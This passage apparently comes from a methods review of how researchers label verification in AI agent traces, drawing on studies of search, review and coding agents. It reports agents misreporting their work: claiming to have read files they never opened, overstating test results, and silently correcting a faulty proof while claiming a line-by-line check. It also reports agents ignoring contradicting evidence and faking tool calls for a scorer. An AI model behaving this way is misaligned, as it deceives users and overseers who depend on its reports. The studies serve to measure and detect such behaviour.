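
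The number of recoveries annotators can find also depends on how much the trace contains. Traces from desktop and browser tasks include screenshots, and agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in them. The recovery rate was 32.8% in a separate group of web traces that contain only feedback on actions and details of the selected page elements. The two groups also differ in their agents and tasks, so the gap has several possible causes. But if an agent fixes an error on a page and the trace doesn't show the result, annotators have to record no recovery.

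### Verification labels for search agents

In principle, a search agent's queries and results make its checks just as easy to find. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) had a language model read whole search traces and answer yes or no for each of four behaviors. One is "information verification", which they define as validating information across several sources.

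The annotator's prompt describes this behavior in two parts, cross-referencing (comparing sources or running additional searches to confirm a fact) and citing evidence (basing conclusions explicitly on what the agent found). The prompt does not specify whether a trace needs both. If citing evidence is enough, an agent could earn the label by running one search, repeating a number from the first result and naming the source, without checking the number.

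Announcing an intention to verify satisfies neither part as written, but the example Jin and colleagues print for this behavior contains only an intention. The agent writes that its task is to "verify if the quoted text exactly matches" an article and lists the words it will search for. Here "verify" describes the question the agent has to answer, and the agent has no result of its own to check yet.

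The paper's case study repeats this sentence in a trace about a different question, the number of participants in a clinical trial on acne. The sentence appears under the heading "Information Verification" in the first step, before the agent has run a search. It concerns an unrelated article, so the agent probably did not write it while working on this question. The case study is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did, but it suggests that Jin and colleagues count a stated plan as verification. In the later steps, as printed, the agent looks for the number of participants and never compares two sources.

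The published rates also suggest that the label is lenient. In a random sample of traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several facts, 93.0% received the label. These traces averaged 2.5 steps, including the answer step, so most can have contained only one or two searches. A single search returns several documents, so some comparison is possible, but the rate is easier to explain if citing evidence was enough to earn the label. Traces from more open web tasks were longer, averaging 4.6 steps, yet only 71.7% received the label.

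Jin and colleagues then used the labels to choose training data. They fine-tuned small models on traces that showed all four behaviors, then trained them with reinforcement learning. On three web benchmarks, these models performed 37.2% better in relative terms than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as those that ended in right answers. Gandhi and colleagues found much the same in their priming experiments.

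These experiments lack the same control, since no dataset contained announcements of verification without the searches. The selected web traces were also longer than randomly chosen ones (6.8 steps versus 4.6), so the models may have benefited from examples of more persistent searching, whether or not those searches verified anything.

A stricter label would be easy to apply to this material. The annotator would find the point at which the agent has a possible answer, then look for a later search or a second source, and for a comparison between the two on the fact in question.

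### Reports on files that agents never opened

An agent usually ends its work with a report to the user, who may read nothing else. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the agents' action records. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, judging whether 240 mathematical proofs were ready for approval, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

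A program first determined which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line found in no other file. By this measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of opened files and sorted the report into one of three categories.

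| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim: the agent claims to have read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission: it does not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission: it discloses the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two categories misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

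In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 files against the minutes of a seminar, but it had opened only 21 of the files. Smyth and colleagues classify this report as an omission because the agent did not explicitly claim to have read the files. It might have compared the file names with the minutes, which would make the word loosely true. But most readers would take "cross-checked" to mean the agent had looked at the proofs, and an annotator model that saw only the report would probably label it as verification.

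A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payment service. It had, but it had read lines from only 136 of them. Compiling is a real check, and Luo and colleagues' rule would count it if the agent had written the code itself. But many of the defects that matter in a security review don't stop code from compiling.

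Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify every incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. This measures the judge's consistency, not its agreement with people. When its answers varied, it mostly switched between overclaim and omission, so the combined figure for the two, 80.4%, is steadier than the figure for either one.

The study counts a review as complete if the agent opened every file, which is a lenient standard. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and its review counted as complete although it had read only 57% of the lines. On the other hand, Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews and not to agents' work in general.

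The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of these, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. The comparison shows that incomplete reviews miss more defects and that overclaiming hides this from the user, but it does not show that overclaiming makes a review worse.

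The rate of misleading reports also depends on the denominator. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take over part of the work. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reports fell from about 46% to about 31% of all 600 runs.

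### Real actions and broader claims

Agents can also carry out a check and then report more than the check established. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims from conversations between developers and coding agents. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of cases, the agent had overstated the success of its work. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed.

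Most of the examples therefore involve real work:

| What the agent did | What it reported | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a code checker and kept only the output line that gives the number of files checked | "All clean" | That line can appear even when the checker finds errors |
| Tested a plugin by itself with a simulated client | The plugin should start normally | It hung when the user started it in the real application |
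| Passed 225 tests and uploaded its changes | "Done" | It had uploaded them to the wrong place |
| Uploaded a fix and found a healthy status for the service | The service is "deployed and healthy" | The status belonged to an older version |

An annotator that only has to decide whether a check took place would be right to answer yes in the first two cases. To notice the problem, it must also judge whether the output supports the agent's claim, which may require knowing details such as which version of the program the agent tested.

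The 3.8% probably understates how often agents report actions they did not take. Users easily notice that a program still fails, but may never find out that an agent skipped a test. For a broader estimate, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 separately sampled reports and found at least one unfaithful claim of any kind in 37.24%.

They also built FaithDetector by giving GPT-6 Astra instructions based on their classification. It compares each claim in a report with the preceding conversation and tool records. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 2,356 claims, about 484 of which human annotators labeled unfaithful.

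| | Precision | Recall | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | about 63 | about 42 |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | about 195 | about 78 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The detailed instructions seem to help a great deal, but the two setups also differ in other ways, such as output format. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

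One false alarm from FaithDetector shows that a requirement for evidence can be too strict. An agent reported that installing a software package had generated a file. The record showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. A guideline that requires evidence should therefore specify which normal effects of a command annotators may assume.

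### What action records leave out

An agent can check its work without using a tool. It might go through its code in its reasoning, work out what a loop does with an empty list, and find an error. This is an enacted check, but Luo and colleagues' rule excludes it because the agent obtains no external evidence. The arithmetic in Version C would not count either. A rate based on action records therefore covers only external checks and is not directly comparable with rates from text-only traces. Researchers could label both kinds of check in an agent's trace and report them separately.

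An action record also cannot show whether the agent understood an output. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect only 1.8% of the time when they had not read all the evidence for it. When they had read all of it, they reported the defect 83.2% of the time, but in the remaining cases, about one in six, they did not report it.

In a smaller test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In some runs the model approved the proof and described the faulty step in corrected form, without mentioning the change. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. Because the model had the file, comparing its claim with the list of opened files would reveal nothing wrong.

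Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

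These figures come only from failed runs, which naturally include many in which agents ignored the evidence, so they do not show how often agents use evidence in general. A language model made all the annotations, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on agreement between human annotators. The annotated origin of the error was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs where they could compare the two, but the human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is slightly different from the error's origin.

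Wang and colleagues found agents that gave a tool a placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", instead of real input. The tool still reported success, so a labeler looking only for a command and a positive result would count this as a passed check.

Records can be incomplete or misleading in other ways. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' logs separately, because without them a file that a subagent had read would seem unopened and an accurate report would look like an overclaim. Wang and colleagues found that 25 runs in one set of 58 ended with an answer that no agent had written. The model provider's content filter had stopped these runs, and the surrounding software had then produced the final answers. Comparing these answers with the action records would test claims that the agents never made.

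Agents may also falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Researchers who rely on action records should therefore take them from the software that executes the commands and keep them where the agent cannot edit them.
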